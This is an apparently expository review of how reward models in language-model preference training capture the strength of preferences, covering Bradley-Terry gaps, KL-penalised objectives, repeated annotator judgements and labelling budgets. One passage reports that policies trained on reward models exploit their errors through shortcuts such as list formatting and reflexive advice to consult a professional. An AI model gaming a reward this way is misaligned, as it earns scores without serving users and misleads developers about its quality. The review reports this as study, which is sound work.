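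They also looked for trade-offs in a real DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 held-out pairs. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the pairs ended up higher than at the start. This is weak evidence of a trade-off, because the loss on a pair would also rise as the model improved if the labeler happened to choose the response that most people like less.

Comparisons between responses to different prompts wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose one improvement raises the true reward from 0 to 3, and another, on a different prompt, raises it from 4 to 5. An order-consistent reward model could assign these four responses rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5. It would rank all four correctly, but the first improvement would raise the modelled reward by 1 instead of 3, and the second by 3 instead of 1.

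### How the penalty brings in strength

When a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses, each prompt is a separate choice, so there is nothing to trade off. The same is true of reinforcement learning without a penalty, if the model can learn to give any response to any prompt. But developers usually do include a penalty for leaving the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) gives the penalised objective as the one behind PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms. For a single prompt, it is

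$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

To find the best model, write $r(y)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and combine the two sums:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators generally don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ gives a proper distribution,

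$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\beta\log Z.$$

The last term is the same for every model $\pi$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) derives the result the same way. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this result as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Real training only approximates this optimum.

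Suppose the reference model writes two responses equally often and $\beta=0.5$. If the reward gap is 1, the trained model should write the better response $e^{2}\approx7.4$ times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. If the gap is 3, the ratio is $e^{6}\approx403$ and the share is 99.8%. A developer who picked the response with the higher reward would get the better one in both cases.

Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer can correct a wrong unit by tuning the penalty. But no value of $\beta$ can correct gaps that are wrong by different factors. Take two equally common prompts with true gaps of 3 and 1, and a reward model that swaps them, as in the order-consistent example above. The last column shows how much of the possible improvement in average true reward is lost:

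| $\beta$ | Better response's share at a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 | Improvement lost by swapping the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | Over 99.999% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 99.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 62% | 82% | 36% |
| 10 | 52% | 57% | 40% |

Swapping the gaps keeps the total drift from the reference model the same but shifts more of it to the less important prompt. This hardly matters under a weak penalty, because the model can learn to give the better response to both prompts almost every time. The shift matters a great deal when the penalty is strong, because the model can then change only a little.

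The exponential formula also depends on measuring the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric, in the usual direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that reversing the direction changes the best model in the same way as applying a strictly increasing, non-linear transformation to the rewards. In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the better response's shares would be 81% and 92% instead of 88% and 99.8%.

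### An experiment with transformed rewards

If only the order of responses mattered in penalised training, transforming the rewards without changing the order should make no difference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, tried such a transformation. They replaced the Bradley-Terry reward with

$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}}),$$

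where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reward of a reasonably good response to the same prompt. Below that level, $u$ rises almost as fast as $r$, and above it, $u$ soon flattens out.

In their example, two responses beat the reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta=1$, training on the original rewards multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by 10. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 1.01.

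The researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model from Google with PPO, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and varied the penalty strength. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed rewards gave better results, according to both a larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2 model. So the size of the gaps affects penalised training in practice as well as in the formula.

Reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained on the original rewards can exploit them to get very high scores. Flattening high rewards may have helped mainly by reducing the reward gained this way. The models trained on transformed rewards relied less on two such shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. The improvement therefore doesn't mean that the transformed gaps matched people's preference strengths more closely.

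Wang and colleagues also tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ alone made no difference, because it shifts all rewards for a prompt equally. Applying the log-sigmoid curve without subtracting $r_{\text{ref}}$ made the results worse. Bradley-Terry leaves an additive constant undetermined in each prompt's rewards, so without a reference response the curve flattens at an arbitrary level of quality.

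Strength can matter even for picking the best of several responses, if the developer adds scores from two reward models. Suppose one response beats the reference response 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their Bradley-Terry rewards have equal sums, but the sum of the transformed rewards is higher for the first response, even though the transformation doesn't change the order of responses on either property.

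### Choices under risk

Preference strength also matters when an AI system chooses between actions with uncertain results, as in Knox and colleagues' example of playing safe or gambling. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that when the result of every action is certain, the system only needs to identify the best result.

Noisy choices can settle a gamble with equal chances whatever the link function, but for other odds the developer may need to know it. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes. The best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. Two different links fit all three figures exactly:

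| | Best | Middle | Worst | Chance of the best outcome needed to justify a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic link | 0.847 | 0 | −1.386 | 62% |
| Nearly straight link | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | 60% |

The system chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives either the best or the worst outcome. If the chance of the best outcome is 61%, the system should gamble under one link and play safe under the other, and further choices between these three outcomes can't determine which it should do. The disagreement is limited to a narrow range of chances, since under both links the system should gamble at 70% and play safe at 50%.

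### When the model can't tell prompts apart

A model with limited capacity may have to treat different prompts alike, and then it faces trade-offs even without a penalty. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, picture a pretrained model as a collection of strategies, with further training teaching it which strategy to use for which prompt. The following numbers fit an example of theirs, in which the model can't distinguish three prompts and must use one strategy for all of them:

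| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

C is the best single strategy, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. If labelers compare every pair of strategies once on every prompt and always pick the better response, A wins four of its six comparisons, C three and B two. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry reward learning without the penalty selects the option with the highest Borda score, which here means the most wins, so it would select A. A model that could tell the prompts apart would need only the order to learn to use A for the first two and B for the third, for a total of 3.

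Whitfill and Slocum prove only that an algorithm must sometimes miss the best model, while Zhao and colleagues also prove how large the loss can be. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm that learns only from order, there are rewards for which the best available model beats the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are far more prompts than the model can treat individually. This is a worst-case result. The proof picks the rewards on which the algorithm does worst, so the loss under real preferences may be much smaller. Zhao and colleagues add that a small number of direct judgements of strength would keep the loss within a constant factor.

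They think this problem arises when reasoning models backtrack, meaning that the models stop to check and correct earlier steps. Backtracking is unnecessary on most problems but needed to reach the right answer on some, much as C is never the best strategy on any one prompt but does well on all three. To test how labelers would treat backtracking, they took 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. It chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. However, because both answers were always correct, the test did not cover questions that a model would get wrong without backtracking. Labelers would presumably favour backtracking on those.

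### Noisy choices and a common unit

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem applies to labels that show only which response is preferred. If the two developers in the proof instead choose noisily according to the Bradley-Terry model, their datasets are no longer the same. Suppose the first developer values the better response 2 units more than the worse one on the first prompt and 1 unit more on the second, while the other developer has the reverse. The first would pick the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 73% on the second, and the other developer's rates would be swapped. With enough choices, an algorithm could tell the developers apart and give each the right model.

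The theorem therefore doesn't rule out recovering preference strength from noisy choices with a known link. Whitfill and Slocum's case against doing so rests on separate objections to Bradley-Terry: that nearly unanimous choices can hide differences in importance, that datasets rarely repeat a comparison, and that their labelers' money values did not follow a logistic distribution. Zhao and colleagues consider Bradley-Terry's assumptions about noise mostly impossible to verify, and doubt that noise reveals much about strength in reasoning tasks. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) points out that most preference-based methods, including DPO, need to know the link in advance.

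Even with a known link, the gaps must be in the same unit on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions rank all language models identically exactly when

$$r_1(x,y)=a\,r_2(x,y)+b(x),$$

with the same positive number $a$ for all prompts. The constant $b(x)$ can differ between prompts, as it can in Bradley-Terry. But if $a$ differed between prompts, some prompts would count for more than they should. A noise scale that differs between prompts has this effect, and could lead a Bradley-Terry model to put a stylistic correction ahead of a medical one.

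Zhao and colleagues show that choices can fail to reveal the scale of the rewards, even when the link is known and the noise follows it exactly. They use the Luce-Shepard rule with its weights treated as rewards, so a response's chance of winning is its reward divided by the sum of the two rewards. If the two responses to one prompt have rewards of 0.9 and 0.3, and the two responses to another have rewards of 0.09 and 0.03, the better response wins 75% of the time on both prompts, although the first improvement is ten times as large. If choices instead depended on the difference in reward through the logistic link, the better responses would win about 65% and 51.5% of the time, and enough choices would show which improvement is larger.

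## Experiments that repeat the choice on the same pair

Researchers have repeated choices by asking the same person again, asking several people once each, and sampling a language model's answer many times. Each method yields a percentage that the Bradley-Terry formula can turn into a reward gap, but the source of the randomness differs between methods.

### Bets on poker dice

Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, measured what small sums of money were worth to people by repeatedly offering them the same bets. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) calls this perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. Moscati (2016) describes the design in detail in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*.

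Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen took part between February and May 1949. They received a dollar to play with at the start of each session. The experimenters showed them a poker-dice hand, the odds of beating it with five dice, and a prize of between 2.5 cents and $5.07. Subjects could refuse the bet at no cost. If they accepted, they won the prize by beating the hand and lost 5 cents otherwise.

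Economic theory at the time assumed that a person who prefers one gamble to another will always choose it. Mosteller and Nogee followed Thurstone instead and expected answers to fluctuate. They recorded how often a subject accepted each offer and called the subject indifferent when the share was one half. They set the utility of no change at 0 and the utility of losing 5 cents at −1. If $p$ is the chance of winning and $M$ the prize at which the subject is indifferent, then accepting and refusing have the same expected utility:

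$$p\,u(M)+(1-p)(-1)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(M)=\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For example, suppose the chance of winning is one in three, and a subject accepts 30% of the time when the prize is 10 cents and 70% of the time when it is 12 cents. A straight line between these points crosses 50% at 11 cents, so 11 cents has a utility of 2. The experimenters used seven hands, with chances of winning from 67% down to 1%, to find the sums with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101 for each subject. They then joined these points to draw the subject's utility curve.

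Mosteller and Nogee used choice frequencies only to find the point of indifference, whereas Bradley-Terry uses them to measure differences in utility. Suppose a second subject accepts the 10-cent prize 45% of the time and the 12-cent prize 55% of the time. This subject wavers far more than the first, but the curve still crosses 50% at 11 cents, so the utility of 11 cents is again 2. If we applied Bradley-Terry's logistic formula to the acceptance rates, the extra 2 cents would be worth 1.7 to the first subject and 0.4 to the second. Mosteller and Nogee got the size of the utilities from the odds of the dice, so it didn't depend on the subject's noise scale or on a link function.

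Mosteller and Nogee obtained a curve for every subject except one undergraduate, whose choices were too erratic. The students' curves mostly flattened as the sums grew, while the guardsmen's mostly steepened, meaning the guardsmen were willing to take risks. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict whether subjects would accept more complicated bets involving two hands. They judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped", but right in their general direction.

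The method assumes that people act on the stated odds. Ward Edwards, a student of Mosteller's, found that bettors act on subjective probabilities that differ from the real ones, and other psychologists had reported that people overvalue small chances. The resulting error in the utilities could be large. If a subject treats a 4.7% chance as 7%, the prize that Mosteller and Nogee record as having a utility of 20 really has a utility of about 13. Moscati adds that some people may enjoy or dislike gambling itself, which would also distort their choices between betting and not betting.

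### Asking the same annotator again

Repeating a bet is easier than repeating a judgement of two long texts, because offers of 11 cents look much alike, while an annotator may recognise a distinctive answer and repeat the earlier verdict to be consistent. If the annotator's choice probability is 75%, two independent judgements would agree 62.5% of the time. If the annotator remembers and repeats the first verdict half the time, agreement rises to 81%. A researcher who assumed independence would then infer a choice probability of 90% and a reward gap of 2.1, nearly twice the true gap of 1.1.

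Fatigue has the opposite effect. If the annotator forgets the first answer but clicks at random on 40% of the second judgements, agreement falls to 57.5%, and the inferred gap is only 0.8. A long delay reduces both problems but gives people more time to change their minds, and a change of mind also looks like wavering.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this kind on language-model responses. Participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history. The same model had written both, one with access to facts about the participant and one without. Participants could rate one answer much better, slightly better, or about the same as the other. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

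| First answer | Pairs | Same response preferred again | Implied choice probability | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 46 | 73.9% | 85% | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 29 | 58.6% | 71% | 0.9 |
| All | 75 | 68.0% | 80% | 1.4 |

The last two columns assume that the pairs in each row are alike, that the answers are independent and that choices follow Bradley-Terry. They fit the idea that stated strength and consistency go together, with a gap about twice as large for "much better". But the sample is very small, and the difference between 73.9% and 58.6% is only about 1.4 standard errors, even before allowing for only ten people having made all the judgements. Participants also didn't necessarily reverse their choice in the other 32% of pairs, since they may have called the two answers about the same the second time.

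Because the "slightly better" answers had low consistency, the researchers left them out of the data for their reward model, keeping 291 of 673 preferences. This makes sense for predicting clear choices, but estimating strength requires the inconsistent answers, because they show which preferences are weak. A model trained without weak preferences can't learn to give them small gaps.

The reward model predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences of new participants, about as often as people repeated their own. A model could still be more accurate than this, because a person's earlier answer is only a noisy measure of their taste. If the true choice probability were 85% for every pair, two independent answers from the same person would agree about 75% of the time, while a model that always knew the likelier choice would be right 85% of the time.

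In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched existing data for identical or similar items that one annotator had scored more than once. They note that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same output twice, so they used PRISM and PluriHarms, in which annotators give scores out of 100. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of these pairs of items in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

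In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked these cases because the scores differed, so the cases show how large an inconsistency can be but not how common it is. Scores can also drift without any change in preference. An annotator in a generous mood who gives every response 20 extra points would still make the same choices between them.

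Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing A in 75% of contexts can reveal a real but weak preference. They object that the same percentage can also arise when an annotator has no opinion, or is reacting to the wording or order of the responses. Having no opinion does little harm in repeated choices, because an annotator with no opinion who picks at random will choose each response about half the time. That gives a gap near zero, which is also the right gap for someone who has thought about it and is indifferent. Reacting to wording or order is worse, because it can produce a large, stable gap unrelated to quality.

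PluriHarms also found that the more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent ones did, and that leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale, because an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Researchers can at least reverse the order of the two responses when they repeat a pair, so that a habit of choosing the first response doesn't look like consistency. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw some pairs again in reverse order after a substantial delay, and their ratings were highly stable. However, they were rating how similar the responses were, and people may be more consistent about similarity than about which response they prefer.

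### Asking several annotators once each

Several annotators judged each pair in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and Zhang and colleagues found that they disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% and 15% of all pairs, respectively, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. These data allow a direct test of whether pooling recovers choice probabilities. A reward model that has learned those probabilities should predict a clear winner where annotators agree and a probability closer to 50% where they split.

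Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They trained one set of Bradley-Terry models on majority-vote labels and another on every individual judgement. The table gives the average probability that these models assigned to the response they favoured:

| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all judgements | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all judgements |
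|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Training on all judgements made the models less confident and brought their predictions for ties closer to 50%. But their predictions were about as lopsided on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. Reward models trained to predict annotators' ratings had the same problem. With combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average reward gap was 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.34 on sharply divided ones.

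Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small predicted gap identifies divided pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
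| Bradley-Terry, all judgements | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, winners only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance models treat the reward of a response as a bell curve across annotators and predict its average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. In Zhang and colleagues' version, an annotator calls the pair a tie if the two rewards differ by less than 0.5, slightly prefers the better response if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and strongly prefers it if they differ by more. Training adjusts the predictions until the implied shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the annotators' answers.

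For instance, suppose annotators' rewards average 1 for response A and 0 for response B, and vary independently for the two responses. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for each response, 92% of annotators favour A and almost nobody strongly prefers B. If it is 3, only 59% favour A, and 28% strongly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the 59% would estimate a reward gap of 0.4 in A's favour. It would estimate the same gap if annotators chose A 59% of the time because they were all nearly indifferent.

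An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest, but no model could reach 1 on this test, because MultiPref's four annotators per pair only roughly represent the population. If 80% of people favour A, a group of four will be unanimous 41% of the time and divided otherwise, so pairs with the same choice probability end up in both classes. A model with the correct choice probability for every pair should still beat guessing at separating divided pairs from those on which annotators agree about the winner, but the Bradley-Terry models did not.

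The bell curves explain only part of the improvement, because Zhang and colleagues' version also learned from whether annotators said their preference was slight or strong, which Bradley-Terry ignores. The earlier version, which learned only from which response won, detected divided pairs a little better than chance but was much worse at predicting the winner.

These results weaken the case for relying on pooling, but they don't contradict the theorem of Sun and colleagues, which concerns what happens as the number of comparisons grows. MultiPref has only 10,000 pairs. Two much larger public reward models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, scored 0.494 and 0.400 on MultiPref, but their developers had trained them on other data. The experiment does show that a reward model can predict winners reasonably well and still have gaps that give almost no information about how divided people are.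 Such a model could even pass a calibration test, because the test averages over many pairs.

### Sampling a language model's answers

A language model can answer the same question thousands of times without fatigue, and it keeps no memory between separate conversations, so it fits the theory's assumption that the labeler forgets earlier answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) used this kind of repeated questioning to study the preferences of language models themselves.

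They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". For most experiments, the researchers put each question ten times in each order, which gives 20 answers per pair. They then fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which every outcome $x$ has its own average utility $\mu_x$ and its own variance $\sigma_x^2$:

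$$P(x\text{ beats }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The link function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so asking about each pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers instead started with a random selection of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then asked mainly about outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. As with human judgements, 20 answers provide the most information about the size of a gap when the pair is closely matched.

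The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Both results concern how the outcomes are ordered. For the accuracy test, Mazeika and colleagues kept only the more common choice from each set of answers, so utilities in the right order would score well even if the gaps between them were badly wrong.

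Their lottery test is more informative about the gaps between utilities. They asked models to compare ordinary outcomes with gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and checked whether the fitted utility of a gamble matched the average utility of its possible results. The mismatch was smaller in larger models. The test resembles Mosteller and Nogee's prediction of complicated bets from simple ones, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the fitted utilities have cardinal meaning.

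The paper's best-known claims are about exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the utilities of different numbers of lives, then looked for the numbers at which two curves were equally high. As with the bets on dice, these estimates depend mainly on where the model is indifferent, so the noise scale affects them less than it would affect a claim that one utility gap is ten times another.

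In this design, the experimenter sets the noise scale. A language model computes a score for each possible next word, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, determines how strongly the scores affect the random draw. If the scores of the two permitted answers differ by $d$, the model gives the higher-scoring answer with probability $\sigma(d/T)$. An answer that comes up 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 comes up 90% of the time at 0.5 and 63% at 2. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found correlations above 0.99 between the average utilities at different temperatures. A correlation doesn't change when all the utilities double, so this result shows that the pattern of utilities is stable, but their unit is still arbitrary.

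### Objections about order and wording

When the choice was close, some models gave the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when the question doesn't allow a tie, and not a sign that it has no real preferences. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns the constant "A" into an even split, which improved the fit for a wide range of models.

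The same answers could also come from a weak preference hidden by a habit of favouring one position. Suppose a model's log-odds of choosing $x$ are 1 because it prefers $x$, plus 3 if $x$ comes first and minus 3 if it comes second. It will choose $x$ 98% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. The average is 55%, which gives a gap of 0.2 instead of the true gap of 1. Averaging the probabilities would improve the fit under this explanation too, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders, as Xing's model suggests, would recover the gap of 1, but it would take far more than ten answers per order when the answers in one order are nearly unanimous.

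Mazeika and colleagues tested whether changes in wording and context affected the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the question after long stretches of programming work. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. These checks do not show whether a model asked for its preferences in a different form would give compatible answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility, measured in dollars, could reproduce the averages of numerical judgements that language models make on a person's behalf, and concludes that the judgements are not self-consistent.

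Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the Thurstone fit on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. To test whether these utilities affect anything besides answers to preference questions, the researchers had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won a competition. In one version the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of language models compared the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

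Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. The test could detect better writing, since urging the models to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%. Promised outcomes also had some effect, because texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against texts with no cause attached.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that an outcome has any value as an incentive. The utilities can still be meaningful, since a preference between outcomes need not affect how well one writes. Mazeika and colleagues ran a test closer to the original questions, and the largest models picked their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. A large fitted utility gap predicts how consistently a model will answer the same kind of question, but so far there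 is little evidence that it predicts how hard the model will work for the outcome.

### What a percentage measures

Suppose each design finds that A wins 75% of the time, which Bradley-Terry turns into a gap of 1.1. In each case, the figure could rise to 90%, and the gap could double, without A becoming any better or anyone liking it more:

| Who answers | What differs between answers | How 75% could become 90% |
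|---|---|---|
| One person, many times | Attention, mood, which considerations come to mind | The person's noise scale halves, perhaps because they read more carefully |
| Many people, once each | The person | Researchers recruit people with more similar tastes |
| A language model, many times | The random draw of the next word | Researchers halve the temperature |

The first row is closest to what psychologists mean by the strength of a preference, because it compares a person's liking for A with that same person's hesitation. A population can be divided even if nobody in it hesitates, and a language model's percentage depends on a setting outside the model. But the first row also has the least data for text. Mosteller and Nogee traced a curve of acceptance rates for each subject, whereas the only figures here for repeated choices between language-model responses come from ten people who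 answered each question twice.

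## More pairs or more labels per pair under a fixed budget

A developer who can pay for 10,000 judgements could have people judge 10,000 pairs once each, or 1,000 pairs ten times each. The better choice depends on what the developer wants to estimate. The simplest quantity to estimate is an average over pairs, such as how often people choose the longer response.

### The arithmetic of an average

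Let $t^2$ be the variance of the choice probability between pairs, and $s^2$ the average variance of single answers around their own pair's choice probability. If $B$ judgements go to $B/m$ randomly drawn pairs, with $m$ judgements each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{t^2+s^2/m}{B/m}=\frac{m\,t^2+s^2}{B}.$$

Collecting $m$ judgements per pair leaves $s^2$ unchanged and multiplies $t^2$ by $m$, so one judgement per pair is best. If every pair has the same choice probability, $t^2$ is zero and the number of judgements per pair makes no difference.

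In the earlier example of useful explanations and padding, the longer response had a 96% chance of winning in half the pairs and a 50% chance in the rest. That gives $t^2=0.053$ and $s^2=0.144$. With 1,000 judgements, the standard error of the average is 1.4 percentage points at one judgement per pair, 1.6 at two and 2.6 at ten. With ten judgements per pair, reaching 1.4 points would take about 3,400 judgements.

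This assumes that only judgements cost money. If a new pair costs as much as $c$ judgements, each pair costs $c+m$ in total, and the variance becomes

$$\frac{(t^2+s^2/m)(c+m)}{B}.$$

After multiplying out, only the terms $m\,t^2$ and $c\,s^2/m$ depend on $m$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c\,s^2}{t^2}}.$$

In the example, if a new pair costs as much as five judgements, the formula gives 3.7 judgements per pair. Using four would reduce the variance by about a third compared with using one. A second judgement is worth buying only if a new pair costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a judgement.

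For ordinary chat responses, $c$ is probably small, because a language model can write two answers for much less than a person charges to compare them. It is larger if an expert has to write the prompt, or if each response comes from an AI agent that worked for hours. Reading time doesn't count towards $c$, since every new labeler has to read the responses again.

### Repeats and new pairs in a shared reward function

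A reward model has to estimate a function that covers many kinds of pairs. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let $x$ be the list of differences between the two responses' features. Under Bradley-Terry, one judgement contributes the Fisher information

$$p(1-p)\,xx^\top,$$

which measures how tightly the judgement constrains the weights. Judging the pair $m$ times contributes $m$ times as much. A new pair with the same feature differences has the same choice probability, so judging it once contributes exactly as much as judging the old pair again.

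Adding a pair whose responses differ in other ways can also help us estimate other weights. For example, twenty judgements of two equally long responses, one with a factual error, help us estimate how much people mind errors, but not how much they like length. With 100 features, 50 pairs leave at least 50 independent combinations of the weights undetermined, however many people judge each pair.

Ordinary linear regression gives a sense of the cost. With $d$ normally distributed features and independent noise in each answer, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to $1/(B-m(d+1))$. For 10,000 judgements, the variance relative to one judgement per pair is:

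| Judgements per pair | Pairs | 100 features | 900 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.10 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 200 | 2.0 | No unique estimate |

Under a fixed budget, collecting repeated judgements of the same pairs makes reward estimates only slightly less accurate when there are many more pairs than features, but much less accurate otherwise. This calculation applies only loosely to neural reward models, because they have far more parameters than pairs but training doesn't adjust all those parameters independently.

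### Keeping every vote or only the majority

A developer who already has several judgements per pair can train on all of them or only on the majority vote. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2026) compares these two options for a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels. The results apply to preferences if each example is a pair of responses, described by the differences between the two responses' features.

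In their basic model, $m$ labelers label each of $n$ examples. All labelers share the same true weights, the logistic function gives the probability of each answer, and answers to the same example are otherwise independent. The researchers analyze the direction and overall size of the estimated weights separately. In a linear reward function, the direction determines the order of responses and the ratios between reward gaps, while the size sets the scale of those gaps.

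Training on all the labels recovers both as the number of examples grows. It is equivalent to training on soft labels, where the target for each example is the share of votes, such as 0.7. The variance of the estimated weights is proportional to $1/(nm)$, so for large datasets only the total number of judgements, $nm$, matters.

Majority-vote labels still give the right direction, under an assumption that normally distributed features satisfy. But the estimated weights are too large, by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$. The majority of nine labelers picks the more popular response more often than a single labeler does, and the classifier learns how often the majority picks it. For a model flexible enough to learn these frequencies exactly, the reward gaps would be:

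| Choice probability | True gap | From majorities of three | From majorities of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.69 | 2.97 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.55 | 7.02 |

Training on majority votes stretches the reward gaps mostly by a common factor, which a developer can undo by increasing the penalty for moving away from the reference model. But the stretching isn't quite uniform. The true gap for a pair where 90% of people prefer one response is 5.4 times the gap where 60% do, and majority votes of nine raise that ratio to 6.9. The problem is worse when the number of votes varies with the type of prompt. If nine people vote on each medical pair and three on each pair about style, the medical gaps grow more, and no single penalty corrects both.

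The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref show an effect in the same direction. On pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the models' average predictions correspond to a gap of 0.7 after training on all judgements and 1.3 after training on majority labels.

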